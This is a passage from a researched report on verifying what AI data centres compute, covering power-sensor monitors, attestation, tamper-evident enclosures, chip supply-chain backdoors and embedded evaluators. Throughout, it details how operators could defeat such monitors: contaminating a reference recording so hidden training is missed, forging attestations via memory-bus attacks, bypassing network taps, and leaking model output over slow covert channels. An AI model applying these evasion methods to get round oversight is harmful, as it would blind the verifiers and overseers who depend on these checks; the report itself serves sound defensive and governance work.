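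The training part of the simulation relies on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part and haven't compared it with real readings. Some permitted work may also have a steady rhythm, such as processing a large stock of documents in batches. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the rhythm of training. Data centres have a legitimate reason to install them, because the power swings of training can disturb the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, since they would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

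### How much hidden work total energy allows

Instead of looking for a pattern, a verifier could add up the energy and ask whether the declared work explains it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this gives only a weak limit, because the energy cost of a calculation varies. It depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves, since multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. The largest amount of hidden work that a meter cannot rule out is

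hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE] / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy cost of a declared operation, ΔE is the uncertainty about energy for everything else, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden operation.

On an Nvidia A100, an operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the data. Suppose the declared work runs 131 trillion of these operations a second, which is 42% of the chip's capacity of 312 trillion. The verifier has to allow for the higher energy use, so an operator who picks data that needs the least energy frees 131 × 1.09 ≈ 143 watts. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 41 watts. Hidden operations on 8-bit numbers can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion of them a second. That is 1.16 times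 the chip's entire 16-bit capacity, but it fits into the unused time because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

This is a worst case that real programs may be unable to reach, and its lowest-energy hidden operations multiply zeros, which does no useful work. In a practical trial, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy limit.

A verifier with network taps could rerun the declared work to find how much energy it should have used. This lowers the worst case for hidden work from 1.16 chips' worth to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. No deployable method can yet observe clock speed from outside. Further assumptions about idle power and the kind of work an operator would hide reduce the limit to 0.059. If that figure applied to a data centre with 100,000 chips,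 an operator could still hide the work of 5,900 chips, but nobody has extended the calculation beyond a single chip.

### Comparing a chip with its reference recording

The first test of a reference recording with an external sensor appeared in November 2026, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, while the hidden work was training disguised in five ways.

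The check divides the recorded current into five-second windows and computes 25 features for each, such as how much of the variation is fast and how much is slow. An algorithm called an isolation forest then learns what declared work looks like, without using any examples of training workloads. It repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random feature values and counts how many splits it takes to separate a new window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits and get a high score.

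The reference consists of two sets of recordings of declared work. The algorithm learns what is normal from the first set. The second is used to set the threshold for how much deviation to allow, which is the score that 95% of the windows in that set stay below. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes among periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and in the others it started after a median of 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

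The false-alarm result is weaker than it sounds, because the chip was idle for all but about 29 minutes of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarm during those 29 minutes of decode, but so short a test can't exclude a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prefill. The disguises weren't designed to defeat this monitor, and they didn't include the diluted fine-tuning that was hardest for both classifiers to identify. The margin was also thin, since the best-hidden run's lowest score was 0.658 and the threshold was 0.629.

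Kimpson also examined how long a reference stays valid. Recordings of decode from several days matched one another well, and the full reference flagged only 5 of 850 windows. But a reference made from four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the monitor flagged all prefill. An inspector would therefore have to record every permitted kind of work, on several days.

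An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific calculations unrelated to AI triggered alarms almost continuously, as did training runs that discarded every update and so changed no weights. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

### Loud and silent failures

The operator controls the chip while the inspector records the reference, so the reference is an obvious target for tampering. Even an honest recording may be incomplete. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which declared work sets off alarms and the verifier learns that something is wrong, from silent ones, in which the monitor misses hidden training and seems to be working normally.

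| Problem with the reference | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle and prefill missing from both parts | Detected, but the alarm is often on already | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Idle missing from the part that defines normal work, but present in the part that sets the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| A little training in the part that sets the threshold | The best-hidden run missed | Fewer alarms | Silent |
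| Training in the part that defines normal work | Similar training missed | Fewer alarms | Silent |

The second case can come from mistakenly including idle windows when setting the threshold. The algorithm wasn't trained on data from an idle chip, so it gives these windows very high scores. In Kimpson's test, they raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training.

Deliberate contamination takes very little time. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half, to the 340 windows used to set the threshold, so training made up just over 5% of the set. Because the threshold is set so that 5% of the windows exceed it, it rose into the range of the training scores, and the monitor missed every window of the best-hidden run. In the data that defines normal work, 7% full fine-tuning was enough to make another full fine-tuning run look normal.

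A verifier can test the monitor by having the chip do some training openly and checking for an alarm. This exposes the mistake with idle time, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of windows of known training, where a working one flags all of them. It doesn't expose the minute and a half of contamination, because ordinary training scores well above even the raised threshold. That monitor still flagged over 99% of known training while missing training that ran alongside inference. Passing the test therefore shows only that the monitor detects the kind of training tested. The test work should resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden work might, so the verifier still has to anticipate disguises.

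The better protection is to supervise the recording closely enough that the operator cannot train during it. Nuclear warhead inspectors face the same problem with their templates.

### False alarms across many chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. If 100,000 GPUs each had their own monitor and the same rate applied to all of them, the total would be

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

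This is only an illustration, because it extrapolates from one alarm on one mostly idle chip. The true rate for a busy data centre could be much higher or lower. But it shows that inspectors couldn't investigate every alarm, and that a seemingly excellent laboratory result may be far from good enough in practice.

Large training runs offer a way out because they involve many chips at once. Suppose the monitors report in groups of eight, and a group raises an alarm only if at least three of its chips do so within the same minute. At the rate above, one chip has a false alarm in a given minute with probability 1/(8.8 × 60), or about 0.0019. If the false alarms are independent, the probability for a group is about

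56 × 0.0019³ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷

where 56 is the number of ways to choose three chips out of eight. For 12,500 groups, that comes to about one false alarm every three and a half hours. In reality the alarms would not be fully independent, since chips in a group often do the same work and a harmless software update could set them all off together. The rule would also miss fine-tuning on one or two chips. A verifier could follow up the remaining alarms automatically by replaying some of the work that the chips had declared for that minute, and send a person only if the replay failed.

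### What raw readings reveal about a model

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, data or program code. But the patterns that distinguish training from inference also distinguish one model from another. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) showed that a cloud customer could learn about another customer's model on the same GPU by reading the GPU's power and temperature only seven times a second. Their software identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and, among the configurations they tested, determined its number of layers and attention heads, two basic design features, with 100% accuracy. Nvidia responded that operators should turn off such readings for sensitive uses.

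Stealing the weights is much harder. *Guess My Weight* describes an attack that recovers a single weight from power measurements, but a large model has hundreds of billions of them. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements who tried to copy whole image-recognition networks. The number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of layers. A working copy took 5,000 measurements for a network with 8 layers and 20,000 for one with 11, and 200,000 were too few for one with 21. With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million. A monitor that runs for years could collect that many, so modern models are protected mainly by their depth, and better attacks may appear.

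Customers' messages may also be at risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text by working out which parts of a mixture-of-experts model had processed it. Even a crude power reading would show a competitor how busy a service is and when a training run starts.

The volume of data adds to the problem. Kimpson's probe produces about 200,000 readings a second at two bytes each, or roughly 35 gigabytes a day from one chip. That is far more than is needed to signal a change, so the data would be analyzed next to the sensor, behind an information barrier.

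Power analysis suits such a barrier better than hashing does because it needs little computing power, whether it runs a few hundred decision trees or searches 36 short spectra every five minutes. The two sides could therefore use a small, slow processor that is easier to inspect. They could also choose a slower sensor, since a device can't leak detail it never measured. A building-level meter also benefits the operator by measuring the combined power of thousands of chips, which obscures what any one of them is doing.

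### Changes that leave no trace in the power supply

Power readings reflect the amount and timing of calculation, and many changes that matter to an assessment alter neither.

| Change | Expected effect on power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips move from inference to large-scale training | A strong, regular rhythm | Detected in simulation, and on single chips with small-scale training |
| Light fine-tuning mixed into inference | Short, rare dips | Detected 48–88% of the time without a special rule |
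| A model with a different design replaces the approved one | A different pattern | Chaudhuri and colleagues could identify model families |
| A fine-tuned copy of the approved model replaces it | Almost none, since the calculations have the same size and order | No test in these studies |
| A new system prompt | None, or slightly more or less prefill | No test in these studies |
| A relaxed filter | None, or slightly longer answers | No test in these studies |

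An edited system prompt is the clearest example of a change that power and current measurements would miss. The chip still multiplies the same matrices in the same order, and a prompt that permits dangerous advice can be as long as one that forbids it. Different words change the numbers passing through the chip, which slightly affects its energy use, but every customer's question also does this. To detect the new prompt, a verifier would need evidence about the text itself, such as a hash of the traffic and a replay of the answer.

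## Protecting the monitor, and how much of it has been built

Even a monitor that could detect every edited prompt would be of little use if the operator could tamper with it unnoticed. The operator owns the building, employs the technicians and may have months to work on the equipment undisturbed. The verifier has opportunities too, because it often supplies part of the device and could have hidden something in it. A monitor can fail in several ways:

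| Failure | Example | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Opened enclosure | Someone attaches a wire inside the monitor and feeds it false readings | "Unchanged" |
| Replaced part | A technician swaps a power probe for one that plays back an old recording | "Unchanged" |
| Stolen signing key | Another computer signs the heartbeats, and the real monitor is switched off | "Unchanged", with a valid signature |
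| Flawed chip | A circuit added at the factory ignores certain work or leaks secrets | Messages that look normal |
| Bypassed cable | Staff lay a second fibre around a network tap | A correct report on the traffic that still passes the tap |

In each case the verifier may notice nothing. A stolen key does the most damage because the thief no longer needs the monitor. Many of the defences are therefore designed so that reaching the key destroys it.

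### Enclosures that detect tampering

Makers of security hardware have put sensitive chips in protective enclosures for decades. In one common design, which Petrie and Aarne describe, a thin conductor runs back and forth through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit inside continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall changes the measurement, which causes the circuit to erase the secret keys. A battery keeps the circuit running if someone cuts the power. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. If each sensor can trigger the erasure independently, an attacker can't prevent it by disabling a single part.

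Another design needs no battery. A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce, such as variations in the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall. The device stores no key while it is off. Damage to the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer derive the right key. But deriving the key can take seconds, and the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. When the device uses the key, the key also travels along wires inside the chip, where an attacker with the right instruments may be able to read it.

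Radio waves can protect the whole interior of a case. A transmitter fills it with a signal, and a receiver measures the pattern of reflections, which changes when somebody inserts a tool. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) points out that the original version assumed attackers could not predict how their tools would affect the signal. An attacker might build a copy of the case and practise on it. The paper therefore adds a panel whose reflections the device can change, so an attacker would have to imitate a pattern that keeps shifting. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of the radio prototype they reviewed had used only metal probes.

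An enclosure built for enforcement has to disable the AI chip when it detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne's options include capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip and, more experimentally, a material on its surface that burns at a high temperature. A change monitor only has to erase its own signing key, which stops the heartbeats.

A cheaper enclosure would only show an inspector that someone had opened it. That deters an operator who wants to stay undetected in the long run, but the tampering can go unnoticed until the next inspection. If inspectors visit every January, an operator who extracts the key in February can send false heartbeats for eleven months. An enclosure that erases the key when opened reduces the delay to a few missed heartbeats. Visible evidence may be enough to deter a supplier that would lose its licence after a failed inspection, but a state racing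 to finish a secret training run might accept being exposed afterwards.

The best commercial enclosures carry the top rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic devices. In April 2025, four products had this rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers broke an older IBM device. The manufacturers publish little about how the protection works because secrecy is part of the defence. This secrecy conflicts with the plan for both sides to examine the monitor's design. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such attackers as an open problem.

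Nobody knows how much it would cost per device to open an enclosure without leaving a trace. If it cost $100,000, an operator who needed 10,000 compromised chips for a secret training run would have to spend $1 billion. But if one processor collects all the chips' results and signs a single status for the site, the operator could attack just that processor for $100,000. That processor would need much stronger protection than the others, or the two sides could require signatures from several processors in different places.

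An enclosure around an AI chip also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. In a liquid-cooled system, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Each time a technician opens an enclosure for repairs, somebody has to check that the repair is not a cover for tampering. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but it contains more parts that can fail and gives an attacker who breaks in access to many chips at once. Spare chips inside could take over from broken ones. A small monitor beside a power cable avoids most of these problems because it produces little heat and an inspector can replace it whole.

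TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says that they prevent nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips and would stop attackers from stealing weights or disabling governance mechanisms. The post gives no test results, and the company was seeking engineers to design and prototype the tamper sensors, so these were goals more than demonstrated properties.

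For existing data centres, Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with the kinds of seals, locks and cameras that nuclear inspectors use. They expect a usable combination to take one to three years. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but defeating seals on a large share of the machines in a busy data centre, under cameras, would be much harder than doing it once in a laboratory.

### What the attacks of 2025 mean for attestation

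Attestation works only if the processor keeps its signing key and its memory private, even from whoever runs the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as a separation between the cloud provider that runs the chip, the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) had already warned that this protection assumes an honest manufacturer and does not cover physical attacks on the chip.

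In 2025 several research groups showed that a physical attack could be cheap. A processor's main memory sits on separate modules, so the processor encrypts data before sending it there. The researchers placed a device between the processor and the memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data stored in the same place always looked the same after encryption, and the researchers could work out secrets from these repetitions. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory. In October, TEE.fail extended the method to the current type, DDR5. Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 among the platforms concerned.

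According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation that contained nonsensical measurements but still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. The attack took about 15 minutes. It also affected Nvidia's GPUs indirectly. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that Nvidia's protected mode relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so breaking that machine also breaks the GPU's attestation.

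Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against attacks that require physical access. AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. The researchers suggested changes to software but expected them to be expensive, and they had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. An update to the processor's internal code can't repair the memory encryption, according to *Physical integrity*, so the affected processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in service.

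The manufacturers' position is reasonable for their main customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers and dishonest administrators working remotely, and the cloud company has little reason to take its own machines apart. An AI operator under a treaty, however, may have a strong reason to open its own servers.

An operator with a stolen key could use an unprotected machine to sign a false statement that the approved model was running. A random challenge from the verifier would not help, because the operator could sign that too. The manufacturer can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but it has no reason to investigate if the operator stole the key secretly. Trials that protect both sides are also vulnerable when an auditor runs secret test questions inside an enclave on the company's premises. A company that could read the enclave's memory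 could see the questions and prepare its model for the test.

VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every data connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and that it is the first product to extend this protection across a whole rack. This would simplify attestation for large models, which run on many chips. Encryption alone doesn't show that the system could withstand an attack by its owner, because the memory traffic that TEE.fail exploited was also encrypted.

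Attestation is therefore still good evidence when the threat is a remote attacker, careless configuration, or a company that would not risk opening its servers. Convincing a rival state also requires an enclosure around the server, or inspectors and cameras to detect anyone working on it.

### Chips that may not match their design

An enclosure protects a chip only once it is closed. A hidden flaw could enter earlier, during design, manufacture or shipping. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to prevent this and concludes that no single technique is sufficient. Cankaya and colleagues, summarising the survey, name three attacks that a highly capable adversary could use and that no update can repair once the chip is in service.

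Each attack evades a different kind of check. Chip designers buy many ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, and one of these may contain a hidden function. The finished chip then matches its design, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the function. A factory could also alter the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how each transistor behaves. The wires and transistors stay in place, so ordinary images of the chip look right. Or someone could swap the silicon inside the package after the genuine chip has passed every factory test. Reviewing the design would expose at most the first attack, and supervising the factory might prevent the second. To detect a later substitution, the parties would have to examine the packaged chips.

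Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also want neutral bodies to do the checks, and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. A change monitor would be a good candidate for the strictest level because it is a small part of a data centre, and everything the verifier believes about the site may depend on it.

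Aarne and Petrie describe what such treatment could involve for the Guarantee Processor, the monitoring chip in a FlexHEG. The factory's machines could be locked to produce only the agreed design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise any change to it. People from another organisation would test the finished chips, and inspectors would pick some at random for complete imaging. To plant a working backdoor, an attacker would have to compromise several machines without the overseers noticing and rig the random allocation of chips to test sites so that the bad ones went to a site it controlled. Even then, the backdoor would survive only if the final sampling missed those chips or the imaging failed to show the flaw. Such a regime looks strong in theory, but it needs a chip factory willing to work under foreign supervision.

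Complete imaging usually destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. Ordinary electrical tests are fast but give almost no assurance against a skilled modification that leaves the chip's normal behaviour unchanged. X-ray imaging and stripping a chip layer by layer give strong evidence but are slow and expensive. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes an automated comparison of power draw as a quick check between the two, to make the sample more useful. Most chips pass quickly, a few go to a human reviewer, and fewer still go to the laboratory.

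Random sampling works well when a cheat needs many doctored devices. Suppose a data centre receives 10,000 monitors and 100 of them are doctored. If inspectors take apart 300 chosen at random, the chance that they miss all the doctored ones is about

(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 5%.

If only one device is compromised, sampling misses it 97% of the time. Sampling suits FlexHEG because hiding a large training run would require thousands of compromised processors. It suits a network gateway much less, because one compromised device may be enough. The parties could order several gateways and choose at random which one to install, as nuclear researchers have proposed for their instruments. Cankaya and colleagues instead propose a Secure Gateway Device that does not rely on a processor that both sides must trust.

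Publishing the design lets both sides look for hidden functions themselves. Petrie and Aarne suggest building on OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. For a device with such a narrow task, formal verification could go further than human review. Engineers might rule out a large class of mistakes in the program by proving, for example, that no sequence of inputs can make the monitor output anything except its three permitted statuses.

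A proof of this kind covers only the design as written, not what the factory produced. It also assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks in which a brief voltage disturbance makes a processor accept software without a valid signature, even though the signature-checking program contains no error. They therefore want protection against such disturbances and two processor cores that perform the same steps and compare results. Open designs, proofs and sampling each cover a gap that the others leave, consistent with the survey's conclusion.

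### Watching the building

Even a perfect monitor on one cable reveals nothing about traffic on another. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that network taps are useful only if they intercept all or nearly all communication. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that works on international agreements to restrict AI. Power sensors have the same weakness, because an operator could run some chips from an unmonitored supply.

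Extra cables are easier to block than the other ways equipment can send data. Cankaya and colleagues mention radio emissions, signals on the power lines and changes in temperature. They compare the problem to an insider threat, because the operator is trying to communicate secretly with its own machines in its own building. Their gateway doesn't block these channels, and they assume that someone monitors the site. They think trying to stop every bit is probably futile, because very slow channels favour the attacker.

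Whether a slow channel matters depends on what the operator wants to send. Over a hidden radio signal carrying 100 bits a second, an operator would need about 2,500 years to send the weights of a 1-terabyte model out of the building. But the same signal could carry a megabyte a day, which is well over 100,000 words of text, so the operator could run an undeclared model inside the building and read its answers elsewhere. Site monitoring therefore has to be much stricter if the agreement covers secret use of a model than if it covers only the transfer of weights.

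Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining attestations from a data centre's components with tamper-evident cameras and a log of who entered which room. Outside parties could check the combined evidence. If a server went silent for 20 minutes, the verifier could find out whether anyone had been standing beside it. This would help against attacks like TEE.fail, which require access to the inside of a server.

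Cameras can also leak secrets, because recordings show how the operator arranges its equipment and how often it repairs it. The footage could stay on site, with its hashes sent out daily. Inspectors could then view the minutes around an alarm and use the hashes to check that nobody had edited them. Guards, cameras and inspections also cost money every year, but Cankaya acknowledges that the security of his overall design depends partly on physical monitoring.

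### How much exists

The data diode and attestation are the only parts of a change-detection system that are established products, and neither was designed to withstand an operator who wants to deceive the verifier.

| Technology | Largest demonstration | Cost or time estimate | Missing engineering step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Commercial products at up to 25 gigabits a second, some with the highest Common Criteria grade | $30,000 for one product in 2005; open designs aim to cost far less | A release circuit, acceptable to both sides, that limits the content and timing of messages |
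| Attestation | Commercial servers and racks of 72 GPUs; audits only on small systems | About 1% less throughput in one simulation | Protection against an operator who opens the server |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power | 2–4 years as an add-on; 3.7–7.9 years if built into chips | Automatic checking of declared work, and an enclosure that allows cooling and repairs |
| Network taps at the boundary | A software simulation at 39 megabits a second | A few engineers for a few months for a demonstration; about $885,000 in equipment for a very large site | A hardware version at 100 gigabits a second, and site monitoring to prevent bypasses |
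| Power sensors | Single chips; a whole data centre only in simulation | Possibly one sensor per chip; no overall cost estimate | Trials on many busy chips, against disguises aimed at the monitor |

Nobody has published a trial of the complete chain, in which a sensor detects a change, a sealed processor turns it into a status and a diode carries it to an outside party. Such a trial could be small, since Cankaya and colleagues consider one inference server, one gateway and one verification server enough to represent the essentials of a bigger site. They also want specialists in computer and physical security to attack the design, which would probably reveal more than another study on paper.

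The nearest real trial is the small one that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran in secure enclaves, which dealt with audits rather than change signals. According to Brundage and colleagues, it used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. The trial showed that two wary organisations can agree on a common procedure, but it didn't test whether the enclave would resist attacks by the company that owns the server.

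Public money has so far gone mainly into designs, such as the three 2025 FlexHEG reports, which the British agency ARIA commissioned. Brundage and colleagues call on governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund a wider portfolio of research and trials, and want the leading companies to host early tests of the two highest assurance levels. They estimate that a single AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and continuous work at the upper levels several million dollars a year. These are loose guesses, but the running costs would probably be small for a company that spends billions on data centres. The technology has to be developed first, though, and no single company has much reason to pay for that.

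Legislators have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a means of verifying their location before they are exported. The requirement is meant to expose smuggling and does not cover whether a chip still runs an approved model.

One way to meet such a rule would be to reuse the attestation that chips already offer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. The method is cheap and works almost in real time, but only once the chip is installed. IAPS suggests following up anomalies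 with video or inspections. The method also depends on the signing key staying in the chip, because a smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a computer near the server and send the chip anywhere. A location law could still indirectly help detect changes to AI systems, by giving chipmakers a commercial reason to improve tamper protection and by producing a register of chips.

The outlook depends on how much an agreement demands. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances. Some would need only existing hardware, while others would require major investment in developing and installing new equipment. An agreement that relies on a continuous signal a rival state would believe is in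 the second group.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While the hardware was still in development, two leading AI companies gave outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

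Such evaluators can detect the changes that are hardest to detect with hardware. A resident evaluator with access to the configuration can read a new system prompt, ask why somebody relaxed a filter and judge whether the change undermines an earlier test. They may also hear about a planned change before it happens. Outsiders with deep access can also find weaknesses in a company's own controls. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents had gaps and did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

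But six people cannot watch every server, and they mostly see what the company's own systems show them. If an engineer left a training run out of the internal records, the residents might never learn of it, but a power sensor or network tap might detect it. Residents also learn the company's secrets, so the arrangement is poorly suited to rival states.

| | Embedded evaluators | Hardware change monitor |
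|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts and filters | Can read them and judge whether they matter | Needs hashes and replay, and cannot judge importance |
| Undeclared training run | May depend on company records | Can measure the chips or their traffic directly |
| Speed | Days or weeks, unless they hear of the change in advance | Minutes to a day |
| Secrets exposed | Most of what employees can see | A few bits a day, if the design works |
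| Available now | At two companies | No complete system |

Hardware monitors and resident evaluators could strengthen each other. A monitor needs somebody trustworthy to check the seals, supervise the reference recording for a power sensor and approve the list of permitted states. Resident evaluators are already in the building and could do all of this. They could also investigate alarms, so that a false one would take an afternoon to resolve instead of requiring an international inspection. A first trial of a hardware monitor would probably be easiest at a company that already has resident evaluators, because the results of the two methods could be compared every day.

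### Could the two highest assurance levels be ready in 2027?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-3 might be feasible in "possibly early 2027" and AAL-4 in "possibly late 2027". They described both dates as uncertain and conditional on significant investment beginning soon.

The arrangement at Anthropic is a step towards the long stays and broad access that AAL-3 requires, and it came sooner than a sceptic might have expected. AAL-3 lets auditors assume that the monitoring works, so software, ordinary attestation and resident staff could provide much of what the level requires.

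The remaining requirements are demanding. Auditors need full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision, which goes beyond an agreed scope such as OpenAI's. Someone other than the company has to pay them. They also have to account for the company's computing power well enough to rule out an undisclosed training run above the agreed size, and no company has publicly demonstrated this across its data centres. A serious AAL-3 pilot at one company in 2027 seems plausible, but a complete audit at that level by early 2027 seems implausible because only weeks or months remain.

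Late 2027 looks much too early for AAL-4. Its auditors have to detect even fairly small hidden jobs, take apart sample devices to look for tampering, and have other teams attack the monitoring itself. Published estimates of the time needed to develop a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres range from one to three years. If a full programme had begun in January 2026, when the estimates appeared, enclosures would be ready between early 2027 and early 2029. Add-on FlexHEGs would follow between 2028 and 2030 if they proved easy to integrate. Network taps might be quicker, but they still need a hardware version, months of hostile testing and a monitored building around them.

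A demonstration on a few servers could be ready by late 2027 if someone funded it now. It would give auditors their first evidence of how often a complete monitor raises false alarms and how long it withstands a determined attack. Extending it to a site with 100,000 accelerators, in a form that a rival government would accept, would take years longer.
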